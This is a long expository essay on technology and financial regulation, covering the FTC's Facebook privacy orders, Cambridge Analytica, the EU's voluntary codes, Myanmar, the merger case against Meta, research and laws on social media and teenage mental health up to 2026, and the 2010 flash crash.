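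Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC as its assessor. PwC tested whether Facebook was following privacy controls that Facebook had largely designed, and it could rely heavily on what managers told it. PwC's report for February 2015 to February 2017 concluded that the controls were working effectively, although Facebook had learned during that period that an app developer had passed on the data of tens of millions of users. Regulators had similarly relied on banks' own risk models before 2008, although in Facebook's case an outside firm signed the report.

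### Cambridge Analytica

The developer was Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at Cambridge University. In 2014 he paid people to take a personality quiz through a Facebook app. About 270,000 people installed it, and the app also collected information about their friends without the friends' knowledge. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people might have been affected, or more than 300 for each person who took the quiz. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, which built psychological profiles of American voters.

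The FTC had described the same gap in 2011 under "Friends Only", and the order had not closed it. Facebook could keep sharing friends' data with apps as long as it did not mislead users about this, but according to the FTC (2019) it did mislead them. Four months after the order became final, Facebook removed a notice about the sharing from its main privacy page. In April 2014 it announced that apps would no longer get friends' data, but separately told existing developers that they could collect it for another year. The FTC alleged that some sharing continued until at least June 2018.

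Facebook generally did not screen developers before giving them access to user data. It required them to accept its rules, then enforced those rules inconsistently, often depending on whether it earned money from the developer. When *The Guardian* reported in December 2015 that Cambridge Analytica had Facebook users' data, Facebook asked for the data to be deleted and accepted assurances that it had been, but did not tell the users. Most people learned of the transfer in March 2018, from a former Cambridge Analytica employee.

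It is doubtful that the profiles changed any votes. Britain's data protection regulator concluded in 2020 that Cambridge Analytica had mostly used methods common in the industry, and that its own staff had doubts about them. Taking the data violated users' privacy either way. A 2012 ban on giving apps the data of users' friends would have prevented most of that violation, and compliance would have been easier to check than with a promise to run a reasonable privacy programme.

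### The $5 billion settlement

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 18 times the largest earlier privacy penalty. The penalty equaled 9 percent of Facebook's 2018 revenue of $55.8 billion and a little under a quarter of that year's profit. Facebook's share price rose when news of the amount leaked, as MIT Technology Review pointed out, presumably because investors had feared worse.

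The new order corrected several weaknesses in the old one. The assessor had to gather and test evidence independently and could no longer rely mainly on what management told it. The FTC could approve or remove the assessor. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had to certify compliance every quarter and faced personal penalties for a false statement. Facebook also had to review the privacy risks of every new product before launch and report any incident affecting 500 or more users within 30 days.

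The three Republican commissioners voted for the settlement and the two Democrats voted against it. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019) traced the violations to Facebook's business of selling advertising based on users' behaviour. A company that earns more by knowing more about people will keep looking for ways to collect information, and the order let Facebook decide how much privacy was appropriate. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, the other dissenter, would have taken Facebook to court. She objected in particular to the release of claims against Zuckerberg and the directors, which she called "unjustified by our investigation", according to the Los Angeles Times (2019).

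The FTC answered that it probably could not have won more at trial, since judges compare penalties with those in earlier cases. That is a fair defense of the fine but a less convincing one of the release for executives, because the agency gave up a threat that might have mattered more to them than a fine the shareholders paid. Chopra's complaint about the business model was one for Congress to address, because the FTC was enforcing a rule against deception, and targeted advertising is legal if a company is honest about it.

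In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion after a jury found 43 million violations of the state's consumer law (Smalley, 2026, *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling*). The case concerned what Facebook had told the public about its handling of data, misinformation and hate speech. The judge found that Facebook had promised to investigate its apps thoroughly while knowing that its records were too poor to do so. Meta plans to appeal. If the ruling survives, a state of about two million people will have imposed a penalty five times the federal one, twelve years after Kogan collected the data.

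The 2019 order is still in dispute. In 2023 the FTC proposed to tighten it, partly to stop Meta from profiting from minors' data. According to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*, a lawyer for Meta argued in November 2026 that only the court has jurisdiction over the settlement. A company can contest each small correction to a consent order, so these orders are harder to correct than they look.

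### Europe's voluntary codes

In May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed a code on illegal hate speech with the European Commission, the EU's executive. They promised to review most valid complaints within 24 hours and remove illegal posts. The Commission checked compliance by having outside organisations send complaints for several weeks at a time and record how the companies responded.

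| Commission review | Complaints assessed within 24 hours | Reported posts removed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| May 2017 | 51% | 59% |
| January 2018 | 82% | 70% |
| February 2019 | 89% | 72% |
| June 2020 | 90% | 71% |
| October 2021 | 81% | 63% |
| November 2022 | 64% | 64% |

The companies improved quickly while several European governments were threatening legislation, and Germany passed a law with heavy fines in 2017. Their performance later slipped, and the Commission could do little except publish the figures. More companies joined over the years, so the rounds are not strictly comparable. A more basic limit is that the figures measure only how companies treated reported posts, not how much hate speech users saw or how many of the deleted posts were legal.

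Compliance with the code on disinformation, which Facebook, Google, Twitter and others signed in October 2018, was harder to check. The companies promised to make political advertising more transparent, close fake accounts and help researchers, but accepted few targets. A panel of media, consumer and academic representatives reviewed the draft and called it "by no means self-regulation", because it contained no measurable objectives or means of enforcement.

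The Commission's own review in 2020 found that the code had made the companies more open, but also confirmed much of the panel's criticism. Companies had applied the commitments unevenly, used different definitions and given researchers too little data. Officials could not tell whether the measures were reducing disinformation. A revised code followed in 2022, and Twitter left it the next year. The EU has since brought both codes under a binding law, the Digital Services Act.

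The hate speech code was the more useful of the two because it had a deadline and outsiders tested it. Both gave officials experience that helped them write the later law, which is a benefit of regulating in small steps. But the companies still controlled nearly all the information officials needed to choose the next step.

### Myanmar

Unlike the EU, Myanmar was in no position to threaten legislation. The country came online suddenly after decades of military rule. A SIM card cost more than $200 under the state monopoly and about $1.50 once foreign operators arrived in 2014. By 2018 Facebook had around 20 million users there, and for many of them it was practically the whole internet.

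An early warning came in July 2014, when a false rape accusation spread on Facebook and set off riots in Mandalay, Myanmar, in which two people died. Researchers and local groups repeatedly told the company about posts calling for violence against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Reuters found that in early 2015 only two of Facebook's content reviewers could speak Burmese. Automatic detection also worked poorly, because many users typed in a local font that the company's software read badly.

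In August 2017, after attacks by Rohingya militants, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 people into Bangladesh. Soldiers had been running Facebook pages under false names to spread hatred of the Rohingya. That September, chain messages warned Buddhists and Muslims that each was about to attack the other. Zuckerberg later said that Facebook's systems had detected these messages, but local groups replied that the messages had spread for days before the groups themselves reported them to Facebook.

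Investigators for the UN Human Rights Council concluded in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful tool for spreading hate in Myanmar and that the company had responded slowly and ineffectively. Facebook accepted that it had not done enough. It hired dozens more Burmese speakers and, a year after the army began its campaign against the Rohingya, removed the accounts of the army's commander and other officers.

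No one knows how much of the violence Facebook caused, and the UN investigators asked for an independent study of the question. In 2012, when hardly anyone in Myanmar was online, violence had already displaced about 140,000 people, mostly Rohingya, and the army planned and carried out the attacks of 2017. It is much easier to show that Facebook entered the country without the staff to run its service safely, and that no authority made it hire them.

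A stronger regulator in Myanmar might have made things worse. The government shared power with the generals, and prosecutors were using a 2013 telecommunications law to jail people who criticised officials online. American and European regulators had no responsibility for users there. The only effective control was the company's own judgement, and Myanmar brought in very little advertising money.

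### Instagram and WhatsApp

Facebook bought Instagram for $1 billion in 2012 and WhatsApp for $19 billion in 2014. The FTC examined both deals and let them go ahead. Instagram had 13 employees and no revenue in 2012, so it was hard to know whether it would become a serious rival. This was a fairly pure example of Collingridge's dilemma. But Zuckerberg had written in 2008 that "it is better to buy than compete", which suggested how Facebook saw such purchases.

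In December 2020 the FTC sued to undo Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. It claimed that Facebook had held a monopoly in "personal social networking" since 2011 and had kept it by buying its competitors. Judge James Boasberg dismissed the first complaint in 2021 because it barely supported the claim of a monopoly, then let a fuller version proceed. The trial took place in spring 2025, and he ruled for Meta that November.

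The statute the FTC relied on lets it stop a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, so the U.S. District Court required the FTC to prove that Meta had a monopoly in 2025, whatever its position had been in 2012. By 2025 Facebook and Instagram mainly showed short videos from strangers, as TikTok and YouTube did. Judge Boasberg had not mentioned TikTok in his 2021 and 2022 opinions. He now looked at what users did when an app suddenly became unavailable, as when India banned TikTok or Meta's apps went down in 2021, and concluded that all four apps competed with each other. Meta's share of the time Americans spent in this market was about 30 percent. Without YouTube it was at most 54 percent and falling, which was still too low for a monopoly under earlier cases.

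Delay therefore helped Meta a great deal, though it may not have decided the case. TikTok reached the United States in 2018, two years before the FTC sued, and Boasberg doubted the agency's definition of the market from the start. He did not rule on whether the purchases were anticompetitive when Facebook made them.

The FTC filed a notice of appeal in January 2026. MediaPost's *FTC Petitions Appeals Court To Revive Monopoly Charge Against Meta* reports the agency's argument that it only had to prove Meta had a monopoly at the time of the lawsuit. Meta answered in August that friends' posts are now a small fraction of what its users see, and in October the FTC was still urging the appeals court to revive the case. If the FTC wins, defendants would gain less from slow litigation, but the ruling would not address the eight-year gap between the Instagram purchase and the lawsuit.

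TikTok gave users more choice, which the FTC had not done, so one could also read the case as a success for leaving the market alone. But competition from TikTok pushed Meta into copying its algorithmic feed, which moved the whole industry further from the message boards that Congress had in mind in 1996.

### The case for light regulation

Defenders of this regime think it gave ordinary people their first chance to speak, organise and share ideas without great resources. EFF's *Section 230* (2025) argues that people everywhere can do this because the law protects the services that carry their words, such as email, Yelp, Etsy and Reddit. A site that hosts millions of restaurant reviews could hardly exist if it had to defend each one in court.

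Immunity probably matters more to small companies than to Meta. A large firm can afford lawyers and thousands of moderators, while a new one might not survive a single long lawsuit, even one it would win. Section 230 often lets a judge dismiss such a case at the start. Stricter liability could therefore have protected established firms from new competitors.

Section 230 also made moderation legally safer. Without its second provision and the end of the Prodigy rule, sites would have taken on legal risk by removing harassment or spam. People who want platforms to delete more and those who want them to delete less both tend to blame the law, but repealing it would have unpredictable results. Some sites would remove anything controversial, and others might stop reviewing posts.

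In 2018 Congress made a narrow exception, removing immunity for some claims about sex trafficking. Craigslist closed its personal advertisements within days. GAO found in 2021 that prosecutors had used the law's new criminal offence only once, and that the trade had moved partly to sites abroad, where it was harder to investigate. The exception may have been badly written, so its results are limited evidence about other reforms, but Craigslist's response supports the warning that sites will remove lawful material to avoid liability.

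These arguments justify some immunity. They are less persuasive for immunity as broad as *Zeran*'s, which protects a site even when it knowingly leaves up a defamatory post, because Europe had review sites and social networks under a narrower rule. They also have little bearing on privacy, mergers or the number of Burmese speakers Facebook employed. Congress could have passed a privacy law, or required large platforms to give researchers data, without amending Section 230.

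## Evidence of social media's harms and the laws that came after it

Facebook opened in 2004, but the most careful experiments on how it affects its users date from 2018 or later. One reason is that the effects seem small for the average user and spread over a huge number of people.

Researchers usually state effects on mental health in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people differ. If everyone's mental health worsens by 0.09 standard deviations, a person who was exactly in the middle drops to about the old 46th percentile, a change her friends would not notice. But if 10 percent of teenagers have symptoms bad enough to need treatment, and symptoms follow a bell curve, the same shift would raise that share to about 11.7 percent, or 17,000 more teenagers in every million. A simple experiment needs about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect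 this small.

### Who had the data

Facebook could easily run large experiments on its users. In 2012 it altered the feeds of 689,003 people for a week to see whether happier or sadder posts affected what they wrote. The results caused an outcry when they were published in 2014, which probably taught companies to keep such research private.

Outside researchers needed the companies' permission to study the platforms, and the companies could withdraw it. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook promised academics a large dataset on the links its users shared, but in 2021 it admitted that the data left out about half of its American users. That August it shut the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political advertisements through volunteers' browsers. Facebook cited its privacy settlement with the FTC, but an FTC official replied that the settlement did not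 bar such research. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that showed outsiders which posts were spreading. The privacy concern had some basis, since an academic had collected the data for Cambridge Analytica.

The companies' own findings mostly came out through leaks and lawsuits. In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* published internal Facebook research in which 32 percent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. This is weak evidence of harm, because it records what girls believed and has no comparison group. Court filings that became public in November 2025 describe potentially stronger evidence from a 2020 Meta study, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta then ended the project, and says it did so because the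 method was flawed.

### What the experiments on adults found

In autumn 2018 the economist Hunt Allcott and three colleagues recruited about 1,700 American Facebook users who were willing to leave the site for four weeks for $102 or less. The researchers paid a randomly chosen third to do so. Those who left gained about an hour a day and spent some of it with friends and family. Their wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations, they knew less about the news, and their views on political issues became less polarised. The experiment tested only what happens when one person leaves while her friends stay.

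Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin studied what happens to mental health when a whole community joins Facebook. The site reached American colleges one group at a time between 2004 and 2006, so they compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that already had it with changes at colleges that did not yet have it. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the estimated effect of losing a job. Students seem to have suffered from comparing themselves with others. This is some of the best evidence of harm, but Facebook then had no ranked feed and few people had smartphones, so the result may not apply to Instagram or TikTok today.

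Before the 2020 US election, Meta let outside academics design experiments on its platforms. In one, with about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, some participants got a chronological feed instead of the ranked one for three months. They spent much less time on the apps and saw more political and untrustworthy posts, but their political attitudes hardly changed. In another, Facebook users saw about a third fewer posts from politically like-minded sources, which had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes.

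The academics had the final say over what they published, but Meta's staff handled the raw data. The project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, called the arrangement "independence by permission". Other researchers pointed out in 2024 that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking around the election to suppress untrustworthy news, so the experiments compared the chronological feed with a normal feed that contained less of it than usual. Three months may also be too short to change opinions that people formed over years.

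In another of the project's experiments, which involved about 35,000 users, researchers paid some of them to leave Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the vote. According to results released in 2025, leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations and leaving Instagram by 0.04, compared with people who left for only a week. The effect of leaving Instagram appeared mainly among women under 25.

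Researchers have since found ways to run experiments without the companies' help. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers during the 2024 campaign. Seeing fewer or more posts hostile to the other party for ten days changed people's feelings towards it by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Gauthier and colleagues (2026) paid about 5,000 X users in 2023 to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched to the ranked feed moved towards conservative positions, but those who switched away from it did not move back, apparently because they kept following the accounts it had led them to. Similar lasting effects may partly explain why turning off Facebook's ranking in 2020 did so little.

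### Haidt and Odgers on teenagers

Most of these experiments studied adults, while the political argument is mainly about children. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in teenage mental illness since the early 2010s. In a large federal survey, the share of American girls aged 12 to 17 who had major depression in the past year rose from about 12 percent in 2010 to 29 percent in 2021. Haidt found similar trends in other English-speaking countries and thought no other explanation fitted the timing as well.

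Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, replied in *Nature* that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and found small, mixed or no associations. She argued that where there is a link, it may be because teenagers who are already struggling spend more time online. She also worried that blaming phones would draw attention away from other causes, such as poverty, violence and discrimination, and from the shortage of mental health care.

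Part of the dispute is about which correlation to use. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski used surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers to calculate that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their wellbeing, a correlation of about 0.06. Haidt objects that their figure combines boys with girls and television with Instagram. He puts the correlation for girls and social media alone at 0.15 to 0.20, which would explain 2 to 4 percent of the variation. Neither correlation establishes whether the use or the unhappiness came first.

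Studies that follow the same children over time help with this, but their results conflict. Nagata and colleagues (2025) tracked nearly 12,000 American children from the age of 9 or 10. When a child's social media use rose above that child's own average, depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, while a rise in symptoms did not predict more use. But a University of Manchester study of 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 found no sign that heavier use led to anxiety or depression the next year.

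Haidt's best reply to the small effects is that experiments on individuals miss the main harm. A girl who quits Instagram by herself may lose touch with her friends, but she would lose much less if they all quit. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found something like this among American college students, who wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks by themselves but would have paid $28 for everyone at their college to give it up together. This shows that many users feel trapped, but it doesn't show that the app makes them ill. A trial announced in Bradford, England, in January 2026 should be more informative because it is designed to limit social media for whole school year groups, about 4,000 pupils in all.

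Odgers is right that nobody has yet shown that social media caused most of the rise in teenage depression, but the existing studies could easily have missed a large effect on whole groups of friends, as Haidt argues. Haidt and his critics also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. He would make companies show that a product is safe for children, as makers of medicines must, whereas his critics want evidence that a restriction would help before a government limits what teenagers may read and say.

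### Four laws and their timetables

Germany acted first and fastest because it didn't need proof of psychological harm. Its Network Enforcement Act of 2017 required large platforms to remove posts that were already criminal under German law, within 24 hours if they were plainly illegal. The other laws require companies to assess and reduce risks, or to keep children off their platforms.

| Law | First proposal | Passed | Main duties began | First fine |
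|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Network Enforcement Act | March 2017 | June 2017 | January 2018 | July 2019: Facebook, €2 million |
| EU, Digital Services Act | December 2020 | October 2022 | August 2023 for the largest platforms | December 2025: X, €120 million |
| UK, Online Safety Act | April 2019 | October 2023 | March 2025; child safety, July 2025 | October 2025: 4chan, £20,000 |
| Australia, minimum age of 16 | November 2024 | November 2024 | December 2025 | None by late October 2026 |

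Germany fined Facebook over how it reported complaints. In the first half of 2018, YouTube and Twitter each reported more than 200,000 complaints under the law, while Facebook, which had made its complaint form hard to find, reported complaints about fewer than 2,000 posts. Critics had warned that the law would make companies delete legal posts to be safe, and these figures can't show whether it did. The law may well have prevented some violence. The economists Rafael Jiménez Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that after it took effect, crimes against refugees fell more in places where far-right social media had been popular. The EU's law has since replaced most of Germany's.

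The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks they create, submit to audits and give approved researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide revenue. The first fine, against X, came almost exactly five years after the law was proposed, and one of the three violations was obstructing researchers' access to public data. Detailed rules for access to private data took effect only in October 2025. In February 2026 the European Commission provisionally found that TikTok's addictive design, including endless scrolling and autoplay, broke the law.

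Britain took six and a half years to go from a policy paper to a fine. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, but its largest fine in 2025 was £1 million, on a pornography company without proper age checks. It also fined the message board 4chan for ignoring its requests for information.

### Australia's first year

The Australian law requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to stop anyone under 16 from having an account. It does not punish children or parents. News On AIR (2026) reported that platforms had removed about 5 million accounts by March 2026. Many of these must have been duplicates or little used, because most children who had accounts before the ban still had them.

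The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, is following more than 4,000 children and their parents for over two years, and it surveyed them before the ban began. After three months, the share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account fell from 52.4 to 42.1 percent, but the share using a platform in any way fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 percent, according to Xinhua (2026). eSafety's *Early days, early insights* found that about half of the children who kept accounts said nobody had checked their age, and only a few said they had used tricks such as another person's identity document. Others had accounts that listed them as 16 or older. JURIST's *Australia online regulator reports non-compliance with social media ban* (2026) says some platforms also let children repeat the same age check until they passed.

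Researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia followed 408 teenagers and found even less change. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85 percent of those under 16 still used the restricted platforms after three months. Evasion also looked more common than in the official survey, with 15 to 19 percent using fake accounts. The sample is small, but both studies suggest that the ban had done little to keep under-16s off the platforms.

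eSafety also found a possible side effect. Before the ban, about one in four parents of children who used social media did not know about it, and three months later it was one in three. Children may have become more secretive, or parents may have assumed that the law had solved the problem. Sleep, sport and time with friends barely changed.

Such early results are very weak evidence about whether keeping children off social media would help them. If losing an account improves a child's mental health by 0.1 standard deviations, but only one child in ten loses an account, the average for all children improves by 0.01 standard deviations, which is too small for a survey of 4,000 to detect. A ban that platforms don't enforce therefore gives children little protection and is a poor test of Haidt's theory.

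Enforcement has been slow because the regulator, eSafety, has to prove its case in court. "Unfortunately, we do not have a fine-issuing button," the commissioner told senators in eSafety's *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*. In August 2026 the agency told a Senate inquiry that it would probably lose in court because it could not force platforms or their age-check providers to hand over key documents, MLex (2026) reported. *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the government's June proposal to let the agency demand board minutes and internal emails. By late October the agency had those powers and the maximum fine had doubled to A$109.2 million, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). The commissioner was preparing to sue Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube.

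### The American trials of 2026

The United States had no comparable federal law, so the matter went to juries. Plaintiffs' lawyers avoided Section 230, which gives platforms immunity for what users post, by challenging design features such as videos that play automatically. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. Meta's lawyer blamed family problems and bullying, and argued that her medical records never mentioned an Instagram addiction. In March 2026 the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million and recommended another $3 million as punishment. Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

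The verdict matters because thousands of similar cases are pending. It is much less informative about teenagers in general, since the jurors had to decide what had probably happened to one person. A second Los Angeles trial might have shown whether other juries would agree, but Meta and Snap settled in the autumn during jury selection.

A New Mexico jury also ruled against Meta in March, imposing $375 million in penalties for violations of the state's consumer law. This case concerned child safety and is separate from the state's $25 billion privacy case. In August the judge found that Meta's platforms were a "significant contributing cause" of a teenage mental health crisis and ordered the company to put $567 million into a fund to repair the damage. Together, the penalties and the fund payment came to less than six days of Meta's 2025 profit, based on figures in Education Week (2026). PBS's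 *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* reports that the judge also limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month but set no deadline, and that Meta said it would appeal.

The judge refused to order changes to infinite scroll and autoplay. *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the judge thought legislators or the executive should deal with features used across the whole industry, partly because changing them at one company would put it at an unreasonable disadvantage, and partly because such an order might conflict with Section 230 and the right to free speech.

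Later that month, eight days into a federal trial in Oakland, Meta settled with 51 attorneys general of states and territories. Their case grew out of an investigation that followed the 2021 leaks. Before the trial, the states estimated the possible penalties at $1.4 trillion, Meta estimated them at $4 million, and the judge rejected both figures as extreme, according to Law360's *Judge Decries 'Extreme' Penalty Bids In Social Media MDL*. Meta agreed to pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if its main rivals accept similar protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*. The judge approved the deal the same day.

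The settlement gives users under 18 a default limit of two hours a day and blocks the apps between midnight and 6am unless a parent lifts the restriction. If rival platforms agree to similar terms, the limit falls to one hour. Meta also has to hide the number of likes from these users, offer them a feed that isn't personalised, and give an independent auditor wide access to its information, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Making some of the terms depend on rivals sensibly addresses the New Mexico judge's worry about competition. But a few lawyers negotiated rules for most American teenagers in private, without the public debate a statute would have had.

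### Who could demand the evidence

For teenage mental health, the laws came late partly because the proof did. In 2022, Braghieri and colleagues published their study of Facebook's arrival at colleges sixteen years earlier. They did not need Facebook's internal data, so some of the delay came from how long good research takes. Better access to data would have helped with other questions.

American officials also had more power to collect evidence than they used. The FTC can order companies to provide information for a study even when it suspects no violation. It sent such orders to nine social media and video companies in December 2020, sixteen years after Facebook launched, and published its report in September 2024. In 2021 senators proposed a law that would have made platforms share data with approved researchers, but it did not pass.

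Legislation sometimes stalled for reasons other than a lack of proof. In July 2024 the US Senate voted 91 to 3 for the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have required platforms to take reasonable care to protect children. The House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. House Republican leaders objected mainly that the bill might lead to censorship, a concern that more data on depression would not have addressed.

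Australia is the clearest case of a regulator that lacked the power to collect the evidence it needed. It had to establish whether the companies were obeying the law, which should be much easier than establishing whether Instagram causes depression. Private plaintiffs in the American cases could obtain Meta's internal documents through the courts, so for a time they could see more of the company's records than many regulators could. A law giving regulators these documents from the start would have been useful whether the research eventually supported Haidt or Odgers.

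### Acting ahead of the evidence

Some researchers now worry about the opposite, that governments have stopped waiting for evidence. Australia's parliament passed the age limit about a week after receiving the bill, and a Senate committee gave the public one day to comment. More than 140 academics had signed a letter against the idea the month before. They thought a ban was too blunt and would reduce the pressure on companies to make their products safer for children who still used them.

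Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Turkey had moved towards similar laws by June 2026, before Australia published its first evaluation. A teenager who is isolated at home, or gay in a hostile town, may lose more from a ban than the average child gains, and an average effect of a few hundredths of a standard deviation would not show this.

The worry is strongest for complete bans. It is much weaker for rules that open data to researchers or let parents switch off notifications at night, because those have few downsides if the harm turns out to be small. There is also a reasonable case for acting on weak evidence when a mistake is easy to reverse, and repealing an age limit is easier than curing a teenager's depression. Australia at least surveyed children before its ban began, which the United States did not do before social media spread. But the ban started everywhere in Australia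 on the same day, so researchers cannot compare parts of the country with and without it, as they could compare American colleges when Facebook reached them at different times.

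## Electronic trading after the 2010 flash crash

The SEC approved its first correction to the stock market's rules five weeks after the flash crash of 6 May 2010. The first clearing requirements for swaps came fifteen years after Born's question about clearing houses, and Britain took six and a half years to get from its policy paper on online safety to a fine. This difference in speed makes the flash crash a useful check on the other cases. But in May 2010 the SEC also proposed a database of all share trading, which regulators and firms were still arguing about in December 2026.

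### How trading spread across venues

In January 2005 the New York Stock Exchange handled about 79 percent of trading in the stocks listed there, much of it through people on its floor. By October 2009 it handled about 25 percent, according to the SEC, and computers did most of the trading.

The SEC encouraged this shift with Regulation NMS, adopted in 2005. Under it, an exchange generally can't complete a trade at a worse price than another exchange is displaying, provided the better price is available immediately and electronically. If one exchange offers a share at $20.00 and another at $20.01, the buyer gets the $20.00 share. A new exchange could therefore win orders from an old one by showing a better price, and slow floor trading became a handicap. Private venues known as dark pools, which don't display their orders, also grew. High-frequency traders, who use computers to buy and sell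 within fractions of a second, came to account for roughly half of all volume.

Competition made trading cheaper for most investors, but it also let a share trade in dozens of places with different emergency rules. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (2010), Senator Jim Bunning complained that nobody in government had examined how a decade of rule changes worked together. The SEC had started a review in January 2010, and Bunning said at least one respondent had suggested such a drop could happen.

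### What happened on 6 May 2010

*Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (2010) announced the release on 1 October of a joint report in which SEC and CFTC staff reconstructed the afternoon of the crash. Markets were already nervous about government debt in Europe. At 2:32pm a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a future on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and it trades electronically in Chicago.

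The company used a program that aimed to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would aim to sell 900 in the next. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and then began passing them rapidly among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster, even though few new buyers wanted to keep the contracts.

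By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen 5.1 percent in 13 minutes. Buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, worth about $55 million, while the program still had about $2.2 billion to sell. The Chicago exchange's system then automatically stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and over the next 23 minutes it rose 6.4 percent.

The fall had meanwhile spread to shares, because some traders bought cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares or funds. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy shares withdrew from the market. Some had left "stub quotes", offers at absurd prices posted only to meet a duty to quote, and investors' automatic sell orders went through at those prices. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, which had been worth about $40, sold for a cent. The market lost $862 billion in the worst 20 minutes, according to InvestmentNews'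 *SEC approves halts for S&P 500 stocks after 10% swings* (2010), and most prices had recovered by 3:08pm.

That evening, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40pm levels. An investor who had sold a $50 share for $19 got it back, but one who had sold for $21 did not. Eric Noll of Nasdaq told the senators that exchanges had spent hours choosing the cut-off and that it was more arbitrary than anyone liked. Bunning called the cancellations a bailout of careless sellers. The cancellations could also hurt people who had done nothing wrong, since anyone who had bought a share and quickly resold it might now owe a share they didn't have.

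### The dispute over the cause

The joint report treated the large sale as the trigger. The Chicago exchange objected that the sale was a small part of the day's volume and that more than half of it took place after prices had begun to recover. Nanex, a market data firm, blamed traders who tried to slow down their rivals by flooding exchanges with orders. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit".

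*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) used records that identified the account behind each E-mini trade. It found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. When few buyers were left at a given price, these traders tended to sell to the last of them just before the price dropped. This speeds up a price change by a few milliseconds on a quiet day, but on 6 May it used up buy orders when hardly any were left.

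In April 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, which exaggerated how much traders wanted to sell. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to spoofing, as this practice is known. His part in the crash is doubtful, because he had switched off his program about five minutes before the low point and had used the same methods on many days without a crash. Still, the joint report had not mentioned spoofing, and the authorities took almost five years to charge him.

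Regulators could act before settling what had caused the crash. SEC chair Mary Schapiro told senators that, whatever had started the initial fall, various factors had magnified it. A trading pause gives buyers time to return regardless of the cause, so the SEC could adopt one while economists still disagreed. Governments had no remedy for teenage depression that was equally neutral about causes, since most proposed laws depended on social media being one of them.

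### Pauses and price bands

Schapiro called the heads of the exchanges to a meeting within days. They drafted a common rule in less than two weeks with FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers under the SEC's supervision. The version the SEC (2010) approved on 10 June halted trading in a share for five minutes on every exchange if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes. It covered only shares in the S&P 500 and was due to expire in December unless the SEC renewed it.

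In September the SEC (2010) extended the pauses to about a thousand large companies and some exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. It also set thresholds in advance for when exchanges would cancel trades. For shares under the pause rule, the threshold was 3 to 10 percent beyond the price that triggered the pause, depending on the share's price. A ban on stub quotes followed in December.

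The pauses began only after a bad trade had happened, so one mistaken order could halt trading in a healthy share. From April 2013, exchanges replaced the pauses with price bands that block such trades. For a large company, the band is usually 5 percent on either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If a share has averaged $40, nobody can trade it below $38 or above $42. If the best offers stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

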